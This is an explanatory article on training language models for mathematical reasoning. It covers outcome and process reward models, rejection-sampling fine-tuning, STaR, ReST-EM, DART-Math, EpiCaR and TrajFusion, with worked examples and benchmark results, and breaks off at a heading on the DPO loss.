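# Process supervision and rejection-sampling fine-tuning for mathematical reasoning in language models

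## Training signals for mathematical reasoning: the basic terms

Process supervision and rejection-sampling fine-tuning are methods for training language models to solve mathematics problems in written steps. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), a model writes many solutions to each problem, a program throws out those with a wrong final answer, and developers train the model further on the rest. Process supervision gives the model feedback on each step of a solution, whereas outcome supervision, the older practice, gives feedback only on the final answer. Both methods belong to a line of work that began in 2021, when OpenAI researchers trained one language model to grade another's solutions.

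Developers can use such feedback to choose which of the model's own solutions go into its next round of training, to pair good solutions with bad ones and train the model to prefer the good ones, or to compute a numerical reward for reinforcement learning. A program can easily check a final answer against an answer key, but a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Judging every step can catch such cases, though it takes far more work because a person or another model has to read the argument.

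### How a model writes a solution and learns from one

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a problem $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole solution $y$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

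Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights, and $y_{<t}$ for everything written before token $t$. The model, viewed as a probability distribution over the next token, is called a *policy*. A *reasoning trace* is the written solution from first step to final answer, and a *step* is usually one line or paragraph of it. The *temperature* setting controls how often sampling picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so it gives the same solution every time. At higher temperatures, it gives different solutions on different tries, and the methods described here depend on that variety.

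Language models write solutions one step at a time, so longer solutions have more chances to go wrong. If each step were correct with probability 0.95, independently of the others, an eight-step solution would be entirely correct only about 66% of the time ($0.95^8$). Current reasoning models often go back and correct earlier steps, which models in 2021 seldom did, so a single error is less likely to ruin their solutions.

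*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) takes example solutions and adjusts the weights so that the model gives them higher probability. The quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose an example solution contains the token "3" at a point where the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The token adds $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$ to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the token adds only 0.51, and the combined probability of all other tokens falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The loss doesn't depend on whether the solution is correct, so training raises the probability of a false line in the same way as a true one. The results therefore depend on which examples the developers include.

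A *reward* is a number attached to a solution, or to part of one. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own solutions, and training raises the probability of those that earn more than the average. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write the goal as maximising the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, y)]$$

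where the average runs over problems and over the model's own solutions to them. If the reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, $J$ is just the share of answers the model gets right.

### One problem, three solutions

A class of 24 has twice as many girls as boys. How many girls are there? Consider three solutions that a model might write.

- **Solution A.** With $b$ boys there are $2b$ girls, so $3b = 24$. Then $b = 8$. So there are 16 girls.
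- **Solution B.** Girls are one third of the class. One third of 24 is 8. Then $24 - 8 = 16$, so there are 16 girls.
- **Solution C.** Half of 24 is 12, so there are 12 girls.

An *answer checker* is a program that compares the final answer with the known correct answer, here 16. A *step grader*, human or machine, reads the lines in order and looks for the first wrong one.

| Solution | Final answer | Answer checker | Step grader |
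|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | correct | all three steps correct |
| B | 16 | correct | step 1 wrong: boys, not girls, are one third |
| C | 12 | incorrect | step 1 wrong: nothing justifies halving |

Solution B is a *false positive*, meaning its final answer is right but at least one of its steps is wrong. Outcome supervision gives A and B the same label, so a developer who fine-tunes on every solution that passes the checker trains the model on the wrong step "girls are one third of the class" as well as the correct step $3b = 24$. Both graders mark C as wrong, but only the step grader locates the mistake. That hardly matters in a one-line solution, but if a forty-line solution goes wrong in line 38, an outcome label marks all of it as a failure, including the 37 good lines before the mistake.

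An answer checker needs a known answer, but an *outcome reward model* (ORM) can score a solution without one. An ORM is a model, usually a language model, that takes a problem and a proposed solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. Its training labels come from an answer checker, so A and B are labeled 1 and C is labeled 0. Although these labels cover only the final answer, an ORM may still learn something about steps. Most solutions that begin by calling the girls one third of the class will stop at 8 and fail the check, and an ORM that sees enough of them can learn to give that opening a low score. The outcome label is a noisy signal about the reasoning, and how noisy depends on how often bad reasoning reaches the right answer.

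A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step. In the notation of Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, the score of step $t$ is

$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})\big)$$

where $s_{1:t}$ are the steps so far and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With a label $y_t$ of 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, a common training loss is $-y_t \log r_t - (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)$. If a PRM gives the first line of solution B a score of 0.8, the loss is $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$; at a score of 0.1 it would be only 0.11. The labels can come from people, as in the dataset PRM800K, or from automatic procedures, and benchmarks such as ProcessBench test whether a grader finds the earliest mistake.

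To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine each solution's step scores into one number. They often multiply the scores or take the lowest. If a PRM gave A's steps 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the product would be 0.91. If it gave B's steps 0.15, 0.70 and 0.40, the product would be 0.04.

### Choosing among many samples

Suppose a model writes ten solutions to the class problem. Five end in 12, four in 16 and one in 8.

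*Majority voting* returns the most frequent final answer. Here it returns 12, which is wrong, because 12 has five votes and 16 has four. The method needs no reward model and works well when errors are spread over many answers, but it fails when the model repeatedly makes the same mistake.

*Best-of-N* returns the solution that a reward model scores highest, with $N = 10$ in this case. If the highest-scored solution ending in 16 gets 0.91, the highest ending in 12 gets 0.55, and the one ending in 8 gets 0.30, best-of-10 returns 16, even though most samples end in a different answer. If the reward model had given 0.93 to one of the five wrong solutions ending in 12, the output would have been 12.

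*Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct. It measures what a model can reach in $k$ tries with a perfect judge to pick the winner, which makes pass@N a ceiling for any method that selects among $N$ samples. Drawing exactly $k$ samples per problem gives a jumpy estimate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) proposed drawing a larger number $n$, counting the $c$ correct ones, and computing the fraction of possible $k$-sized draws that contain a success:

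$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With $n = 10$ and $c = 4$, pass@1 is 0.40 and pass@3 is $1 - 20/120 \approx 0.83$. The shortcut $1 - (1 - 0.4)^3$ gives 0.78. The shortcut is too low on average because overestimates and underestimates of the success rate no longer cancel after the failure rate is raised to the $k$-th power. The gap shrinks as $n$ grows. For 50 correct samples out of 200, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives pass@10 as about 0.94, which is the shortcut's value. The formula gives 0.948.

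### The test sets and where they stand now

Most results in this field come from a handful of benchmarks. GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Paid writers wrote the problems, and others solved them again as a check. The team then estimated that fewer than 2% contained a serious error. Of the 50 questions that an error detector flagged most strongly, 21 were invalid. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives this 42% as the share of invalid GSM8K questions, but it applies only to those 50.

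Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced MATH, a harder dataset, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, covering seven subjects and five difficulty levels. Each solution puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares the boxed answers after standardizing their format, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as equal. The models of the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics scored 40% and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, by extrapolating from existing models, that a model would need $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40%, and they concluded that the field would need new methods rather than bigger models.

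Writing out steps also had opposite effects on the two datasets. On MATH, models that wrote a solution before answering did worse than models that answered at once. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer. The results probably differ because steps help only a model that gets most of them right, and no model did so on MATH in 2021.

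Many later papers report results on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH test problems. *When2Think* (2026) explains that PRM800K had used MATH test problems for training, and that these 500 were held out to keep the evaluation clean. Harder problems come directly from competitions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has two papers a year of 15 problems each, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes automatic checking easy. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) uses a typical current selection of tests, consisting of GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC23 (an easier contest in the same series as AIME), two years of AIME, and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. Actual olympiads, such as the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), ask for proofs, so an answer key is of little use for grading them.

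AIME scores need careful interpretation because the test set has only 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a model with a true success rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 9 points on a single pass. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the variation from sampling the model's answers, but not the variation from which problems the organisers chose.

Most of these tests are now too easy to distinguish the leading models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer separate them reliably. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) rates GSM8K a "saturated legacy benchmark". The best evidence for the competitions comes from MathArena, a platform run mainly from ETH Zurich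 that tests models on newly published problems. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues report in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% there on both the 2026 AIME and the Harvard-MIT tournament. It scored 98% on USAMO 2026, whereas the best model available before the 2025 olympiad scored just under 5% on that year's problems. MATH puts AIME problems in its hardest level, so it is also too easy to reveal much about a frontier model. MathArena has retired all its competition tests and now draws questions from recent research papers. GPT-6.1 Sol has the top score on October's final-answer questions, at 90.4%, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has the top score on formal, machine-checked proofs, at 47.2%.

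Scores on GSM8K, MATH and AIME from 2021 to 2025 therefore no longer represent the state of the art, but they are still evidence about methods. If one way of training a given model beats another by eight points on MATH, that comparison remains valid when a stronger model appears two years later, though the gap may not hold for stronger models. Dekoninck and colleagues similarly consider the saturated tests still useful for evaluating smaller models and new methods.

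### The first verifiers

Cobbe and colleagues produced GSM8K as a by-product of trying to work around the fragility of long solutions. They reasoned that judging a solution should be easier than writing one, so they trained both a generator and a verifier, starting from models of the GPT-3 family. They fine-tuned the generator on the training problems for two epochs (two passes through the data). The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, roughly 750,000 in all, and an answer check labelled each one right or wrong. They trained the verifier, which would now be called an ORM, on these labels. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to a new problem and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest, a method known as best-of-100.

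With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. The team estimated that the gain was equivalent to increasing model size about thirtyfold. With few training problems, the verifier did not help, which the team attributed to verifiers overfitting to the correct answers before learning what sound reasoning looks like.

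Several of the paper's smaller findings are relevant to later methods. The team trained the generator for only two epochs because its solutions began to resemble one another after that. Over many more epochs, its accuracy on a single try kept rising, but the chance that at least one of 100 tries was right fell sharply. The team also compared a verifier that gave one score at the end with one that made a prediction after every token. The second learned more slowly but ended up better, even though its labels still covered only final answers. They guessed that predicting after every token encourages the verifier to assess the reasoning instead of memorising answers.

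The team knew about solutions like B, and noted that some solutions labelled "correct" had flawed reasoning. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so the team suspected that verifiers often relied on coarse cues. Accuracy rose with the number of sampled solutions up to about 400 per problem and then declined, presumably because a larger sample contains more wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. Letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the answer improved accuracy somewhat. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200.

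## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning: training a model on its own correct solutions

Cobbe and colleagues' system had to generate 100 solutions to every new problem. With RFT, developers do the sampling during training, so the finished model can answer a new problem in one try. Developers need an answer key for the training problems and a model that already solves some of them.

The procedure is short:

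1. Sample $k$ solutions to each training problem, at a temperature high enough that they differ.
2. Run the answer checker and discard every solution with a wrong final answer.
3. Remove duplicates among the remaining solutions.
4. Fine-tune on what is left, with the ordinary SFT loss.
5. If the budget allows, sample from the new model and go through the steps again.

Of the ten solutions to the class problem, the checker keeps the four that end in 16. Suppose three of these are rewordings of solution A and the fourth is solution B, the false positive. After deduplication, one copy of each remains, so half of the training examples for this problem contain a false step, up from a quarter. Deduplication gives more weight to rare solutions, including those that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

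### Distinct solutions matter more than correct ones

The name "rejection-sampling fine-tuning" comes from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. The Alibaba team first fine-tuned several of Meta's open LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Each model then wrote $k = 100$ solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems at temperature 0.7. The team discarded solutions with a wrong answer or an arithmetic error that a Python check could find. To remove duplicates, they extracted the list of equations from each solution and kept one solution per distinct list. Two solutions with the same equations in a different order counted as distinct, because the team wanted the model to learn that the order can change. Finally, they trained the original pre-trained model on both the human-written solutions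 and the new ones.

| Model | SFT accuracy (%) | RFT, own samples (%) | RFT, pooled samples (%) | Correct solutions per question | Distinct solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 49.3 | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 52.1 | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 55.4 | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 57.9 | 88.7 | 2.78 |

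The four smaller models gained five to six points from their own samples, and the 33B model gained nothing. It was the best of the five at solving the training problems, with an average of 88.7 correct solutions out of 100 per question, but only 2.78 of these were distinct. That figure seems to include the human-written solution, since the average is already above 1 when a model writes a single sample per question. This would mean the 33B model added fewer than two new solutions per question. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, saying that the larger model had memorised the human solutions during the first fine-tuning and kept reproducing them. At temperature 1.0 it wrote 4.77 distinct solutions per question, still fewer than the smaller models wrote at 0.7.

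Training on all the correct solutions without deduplication gave about the same accuracy, and deduplicated data did better for three of the four models compared. Fifty correct solutions that repeat five calculations help training roughly as much as five solutions. New calculations also get harder to find as $k$ grows. LLaMA-7B averaged 1.44 distinct solutions per question at $k = 3$, 3.94 at $k = 50$ and 5.25 at $k = 100$. Three samples per question were enough to raise accuracy by about two points.

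The other way to get variety is to pool samples from several models. Merging the four smaller models' solutions gave 12.84 distinct solutions per question and raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to 49.3%. Variety may not explain all of the gain, because the other three models were better at GSM8K and LLaMA-7B may have learned from their better solutions. LLaMA2-13B, the best of the four, gained only 0.6 points from the pool over its own samples. Variety is a more obvious explanation for the 33B model's 3.4-point gain, because its pool consisted mostly of weaker models' solutions. The pool also included its own solutions, but they added little. A 65B model gained nothing from the four-model pool.

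RFT takes little compute for small models. Sampling from LLaMA-7B took about 10 GPU-hours, compared with 82,000 for its pre-training. The team estimated that sampling for the 65B model took 4,300 GPU-hours.

### STaR: showing the model the answer

*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this loop before it was called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It started from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and a prompt containing a handful of worked examples. The model wrote one solution to each training problem at low temperature. The team kept the solutions with correct answers, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on them, used the new model to write the next batch, and repeated the process until accuracy stopped improving.

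This loop stalls when the model stops solving new training problems, because failed problems add nothing to the training set. The team's remedy was *rationalization*. For each problem the model got wrong, they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asked for a solution leading to it. If the new solution reached that answer, they added it to the training data without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided. Sampling a solution given both the problem and the answer is often much easier than sampling one given the problem alone.

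Rationalization helped more on some tasks than on others. In multi-digit addition with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round, and the model could learn several lengths of number at once. Without hints, it made little progress on one length until it had learned the next shorter one. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, STaR scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. GPT-J fine-tuned to give answers directly scored 60.0%, and a fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times as large, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, STaR scored 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them. Rationalized solutions covered only 0.5% of the training problems, so they could have had little effect.

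A model given the answer as a hint can work towards it without deriving it. For example, if told that the answer to the class problem is 16, a model might write that half of 24 is 12 and that adding 4 gives 16. The checker would accept this. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried rationalization in preliminary experiments but dropped it because it led to many more false positives.

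Zelikman and colleagues reported the same problem with sampling at higher temperatures. When they tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 instead of hints, they got worse models than when they used neither, which they attributed to correct answers with bad reasoning. Alibaba's team also sampled at 0.7, but their models improved. The starting model most likely explains the difference. GPT-J with worked examples in its prompt solved about 3% of GSM8K, while the fine-tuned LLaMA models solved 36% or more, so lucky guesses probably made up a large share of GPT-J's few correct answers. The Python check on the arithmetic probably helped too.

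### Repeating the loop: ReST-EM

Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind called their version ReST-EM. It simplifies an earlier method, ReST (Reinforced Self-Training). EM stands for *expectation-maximization*, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between estimating something unobserved and fitting a model to the estimate. Here, the unobserved thing is which correct solution the model should have written. Deriving the method from EM shows why fine-tuning on filtered samples improves the policy and what the filter cannot do.

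Let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if solution $y$ has the right final answer and 0 otherwise. The probability that the policy solves problem $x$ is

$$Z_\theta(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The aim is to raise $\log Z_\theta(x)$, but the sum runs over every possible solution, which is far too many to compute. So introduce a second distribution $q(y \mid x)$ that covers only correct solutions. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), which gives

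$$\log Z_\theta(x) = \log \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{q(y \mid x)} \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

The reward drops out on the right because it equals 1 wherever $q$ is above zero. The right-hand side is minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $q$ and the policy, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. The algorithm raises this lower bound in two alternating steps.

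**E-step.** Hold the policy fixed and choose the best $q$. The answer is the policy's own distribution with the wrong solutions removed and the rest rescaled to add up to 1:

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{Z_\theta(x)}$$

With this choice, the bound equals $\log Z_\theta(x)$ exactly. Sampling from the model and discarding the failures is a way of drawing from $q$.

The **M-step** holds $q$ fixed and chooses the weights $\theta$ that maximise $\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This is the SFT objective from before, applied to correct solutions.

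Neither step can lower the bound, and the bound equals the true value after each E-step. So if developers could carry out both steps exactly, the total of $\log Z_\theta(x)$ over the training problems would never fall from one round to the next, but this isn't guaranteed for new problems.

Suppose the policy writes solution A to the class problem with probability 0.3, solution B with probability 0.1, and a solution with a wrong answer otherwise. Then $Z = 0.4$, and the E-step gives A a weight of 0.75 and B a weight of 0.25. Wrong answers get zero weight, but A is still three times as likely as B. Filtering by final answer does not make false positives rarer relative to sound solutions, no matter how many rounds are run.

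Singh and colleagues applied this to PaLM 2, Google's model family at the time. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory exercises from APPS, a coding dataset that uses test cases to check programs. The researchers kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem. RFT amounts to a single round of this procedure, and RAFT, a related method, runs the same two steps on small batches.

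Each round restarted from the base model's pre-trained weights and carried over only the solutions from the previous round. A model that continues from its last fine-tuned version moves further from its pre-trained state every round and can lose abilities that the training problems don't exercise. When the team compared the two options, scores on APPS were similar, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a coding test not used in training. STaR restarted for a similar reason, to avoid overfitting. The derivation permits restarting because the M-step specifies only the target to fit, so training can begin from any weights.

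The small PaLM 2 model gained 5.94 points on MATH and 5.6 on APPS, and the large one gained 6.34 and 6.4. Singh and colleagues contrast this with the shrinking gains at Alibaba and conclude that larger models benefit more. The differences are too small to support that conclusion, particularly as the team couldn't repeat the runs and in one experiment got slightly worse results from 4,000 problems than from 2,000. A safer conclusion is that the gains didn't shrink with model size. One possible reason is that PaLM 2 never trained on the human-written solutions, so it couldn't memorise them as LLaMA-33B did.

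Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, but most of the improvement on the MATH test set came in the first round, and on APPS the second round made the model worse. The team suspects overfitting, and APPS has less than a third as many training problems as MATH. Still, running several rounds helped more than drawing extra samples in one. The large model scored 40.3% on MATH after a single round with three times as many samples, compared with 41.0% after two normal rounds and 41.9% after three.

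Training on the model's own solutions also worked better than training on human ones. The team compared the two on the roughly 5,000 MATH problems that the model could solve, using either one human solution or one randomly chosen model solution per problem. They guess that the model's solutions are closer to what it would write anyway, so training has to change the weights less.

### The bias towards easy problems

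With 100 samples per problem, a problem the model solves 90% of the time yields about 90 correct solutions. A problem it solves 1% of the time yields one on average and none in $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of cases. If a training set has equal numbers of both kinds of problem, the easy ones supply about 99% of the solutions, so the model trains mostly on problems it already solves reliably.

Pooling all correct samples causes this bias because it skips the division by $Z_\theta(x)$ in the exact E-step. That division gives every solvable problem a total weight of 1, however often the model solves it. Without it, each problem counts in proportion to its success rate. A cap like the one in ReST-EM reduces the imbalance in this example from 90 to 1 to 10 to 1, but it can't add solutions that the model never found.

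Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, measured the bias in MetaMathQA, a widely used public dataset. Its subset of new solutions to MATH training problems had none for 51.1% of the hardest problems. The hardest level was the largest group in MATH's training set, but only 10.5% of the new solutions were for problems at that level.

Their remedy is to keep sampling until hard problems have enough correct solutions, using one of two methods. *Uniform* sampling continues until every problem has 40 correct solutions. *Prop2Diff* sets each problem's target in proportion to its difficulty, measured as the share of failed attempts. The hardest problems get 192 correct solutions, and every problem gets at least one. Under uniform sampling, a problem the model solves 90% of the time needs about 44 samples, and one it solves 1% of the time needs about 4,000. Under Prop2Diff, the easier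 problem needs only about 19 correct solutions, or 21 samples, and the harder one needs about 190, or 19,000 samples. They also capped the number of attempts per problem, because some problems would never reach their target.

They compared both schemes with ordinary sampling, which makes the same number of attempts on every problem. All three datasets had about 590,000 examples. Accuracy on MATH, in percent, was:

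| Base model | Ordinary sampling | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.7 | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 39.7 | 45.3 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.0 | 52.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama3-70B | 53.1 | 54.9 | 56.1 |

The gain is nearly seven points for the two weaker models and much smaller for the others. DeepSeekMath-7B had already trained on a lot of mathematics, and Tong and colleagues think such models have little left to learn from these problems, however many solutions developers collect. On GSM8K, Prop2Diff lowered the four models' scores by between 0.6 and 1.4 points. Adding one correct solution per hard problem made little difference on MATH, so the model seems to need many solutions to a hard problem to learn much from that problem.

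None of these models trained on its own solutions, because a different model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, generated all of them. The experiment is good evidence about which problems to sample more, but the accuracies also reflect what the students learned from a stronger teacher. The team drew about 150 million samples, which took 160 days of computing on a single A100 GPU, though they estimate 5 million would have been enough for Uniform to reach its target on 90% of the problems.

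Harder problems probably also produce a larger share of false positives among the correct answers. If flawed reasoning reaches the right answer in 0.5% of attempts regardless of difficulty, about one correct answer in 180 is a fluke on a problem with a 90% success rate. On a problem with a 1% success rate, half of them are. DART-Math collects the most solutions for the hardest problems, where this share is probably highest. It notes that a right answer doesn't guarantee right reasoning but doesn't examine the issue further. Measured false-positive rates vary widely with the model and the problems.

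Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, use a scheme that takes less compute. The model makes two attempts at every problem, ten more at those it hasn't solved, and a hundred more at those still left. A problem with a 1% success rate per attempt then has a 68% chance of at least one correct solution, while most easy problems need only two samples. Training on this data had little benefit. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 74.2% to 74.4% but lowered its GSM8K score from 91.7% to 90.6%. Adding the same data to a set of self-corrected solutions raised the MATH-500 score from 75.4% to 76.0%.

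*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026) reports a similar result from a controlled experiment with ordinary sampling. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 synthetic counting problems, 34 of them hard for that model, sampling 192 solutions per problem. Only 595 of the 7,961 solutions that passed the check came from hard problems, and five problems had no correct solution. On new problems at temperature zero, the base model scored 67.3% and the fine-tuned model 69.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Training on only the easy problems gave 65.9%. At temperature 1.0, fine-tuning raised accuracy by about ten points, but much of that may have been formatting, since rewarding the model just for stating an answer in the expected form raised it even more. Repeated sampling again helped somewhat, with accuracy on a subset of 73 problems reaching 66.9% after one round and 70.1% after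 three. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, reached 77.8% on the same subset.

Many reported gains come from single runs, and scores can vary between runs by as much as the gains. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), one RFT recipe scored 60.1% on easy and medium problems with one random seed and 55.7% with another. A second recipe scored 42.9% and 37.0% on hard problems with different seeds. The most consistent improvement in that study came from a generator trained for diversity.

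### Overconfidence and discarded failures

Every method so far trains only on successes. The model sees thousands of solutions that turned out right and none that turned out wrong, which gives it little opportunity to learn the difference. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, argue that this makes models overconfident. They ask the model whether its own answer is correct and read its confidence from the probabilities of the two replies:

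$$c = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7. The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, group answers into bins by confidence, then average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. A model that is 90% confident about everything and right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence is useless for telling them apart.

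Their method, EpiCaR, uses each attempt as material for judging. A correct solution goes into the training set twice, once as a solution to imitate and once with the question whether it is correct and the label "yes". A wrong solution goes in only with the question and the label "no". The model therefore never trains to write wrong solutions, only to recognise them. After three rounds on MATH, the results for the untrained base model, STaR and EpiCaR were:

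| Model | Accuracy (%): base / STaR / EpiCaR | ECE: base / STaR / EpiCaR | AUROC: base / STaR / EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4 / 38.2 / 42.3 | 0.101 / 0.124 / 0.297 | 0.408 / 0.430 / 0.637 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7 / 43.2 / 43.5 | 0.093 / 0.273 / 0.137 | 0.676 / 0.765 / 0.835 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9 / 49.5 / 49.8 | 0.196 / 0.179 / 0.131 | 0.727 / 0.710 / 0.797 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6 / 7.4 / 8.6 | 0.376 / 0.382 / 0.108 | 0.555 / 0.562 / 0.568 |
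| Llama-3-8B | 13.3 / 13.5 / 14.4 | 0.496 / 0.494 / 0.415 | 0.544 / 0.570 / 0.595 |

Yeom and colleagues' evidence that EpiCaR helps is stronger than their evidence that STaR harms calibration. They describe the loss of calibration as a consistent drawback of training on successes, but STaR made ECE much worse in only one of these five models, Qwen-3-4B. ECE hardly changed in the others, and the Llama models were badly calibrated to begin with. EpiCaR improves AUROC in all five models and lowers ECE in most. However, it nearly tripled the smallest Qwen model's ECE, and on GSM8K, which was not in the training data, it raised Qwen-3-8B's ECE from 0.215 to 0.364 even as AUROC improved. The models improved more at ranking their answers by confidence than at giving accurate confidence values. Ranking is enough for some purposes, such as weighted voting. When the 8B model's votes were weighted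 by its confidence, 10 samples matched what STaR reached with 30.

Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, use failures in another way. Their method, TrajFusion, joins wrong attempts and a correct one into a single training example. The example begins with a wrong attempt, continues with a stock phrase that admits the mistake, perhaps repeats this with another wrong attempt, and ends with the correct solution. The number of wrong attempts for problem $x$ is

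$$k(x) = \min\big(k_{\max},\, \lfloor \alpha\, r(x)\, u(x) \rfloor\big)$$

where $r(x)$ is now the share of samples that failed, $u(x)$ the number of different wrong answers, and $\alpha$ a constant that the developer sets. In the class problem, six of ten solutions fail, with two different wrong answers, 12 and 8. With $\alpha = 2$ the product is 2.4, so the example includes two wrong attempts, one for each answer. If all six had ended in 12, it would include only one. When nothing fails, the method reduces to RFT.

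With 15,000 training problems, Llama3-8B scored 29.5% on MATH after RFT and 36.6% after TrajFusion. With 100,000, the scores were 48.5% and 51.4%. DeepSeekMath-7B scored 4.0 and 2.9 points higher with TrajFusion than with RFT at the two sizes. As in DART-Math, another model wrote the solutions. Both methods used the same problems and correct solutions, but TrajFusion's examples are longer, so its models also trained on more text. A separate test gives more direct evidence that the wrong attempts themselves help. With the number of wrong attempts held equal, choosing attempts with different wrong answers gave 43.2% on MATH, compared with 40.7% for attempts that shared the most common wrong answer, so variety helped among wrong attempts too. Raising $k_{\max}$ from 1 to 4 added 4.6 points, and raising it further to 6 added nothing.

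Unlike EpiCaR, TrajFusion applies the SFT loss to the whole example, so it also trains the model to write the wrong attempts. That could teach the model to make a mistake first in order to correct it, as models did in earlier work cited by Liu and colleagues. They saw little of this in their own self-correction data, which they attribute to using equal numbers of examples with right and wrong first answers. TrajFusion's models wrote longer solutions than RFT's at the start of training. The solutions then became shorter, while phrases that signal a second look became more frequent, especially on MATH.

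## Preference optimization: training on pairs of right and wrong solutions

In the class problem, rejection sampling discards six of the ten solutions, although each of the six shows a mistake the model makes. Training only on correct solutions can make such mistakes more likely. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat on correct GSM8K solutions and tracked the probability of both the correct solutions and wrong ones the model had written for the same problems. The two probabilities rose together and stayed close, probably because right and wrong solutions share vocabulary, layout and much of their arithmetic.

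*Preference optimization* trains on pairs of one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem, such as A and C. Training raises the probability of the correct solution relative to the wrong one. The answer checker labels each solution correct or wrong, so nobody has to compare them by hand. A problem that the model always solves, or never solves, yields no pairs. The false positive B passes the checker, so it can still be used as the preferred solution.

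### The DPO loss

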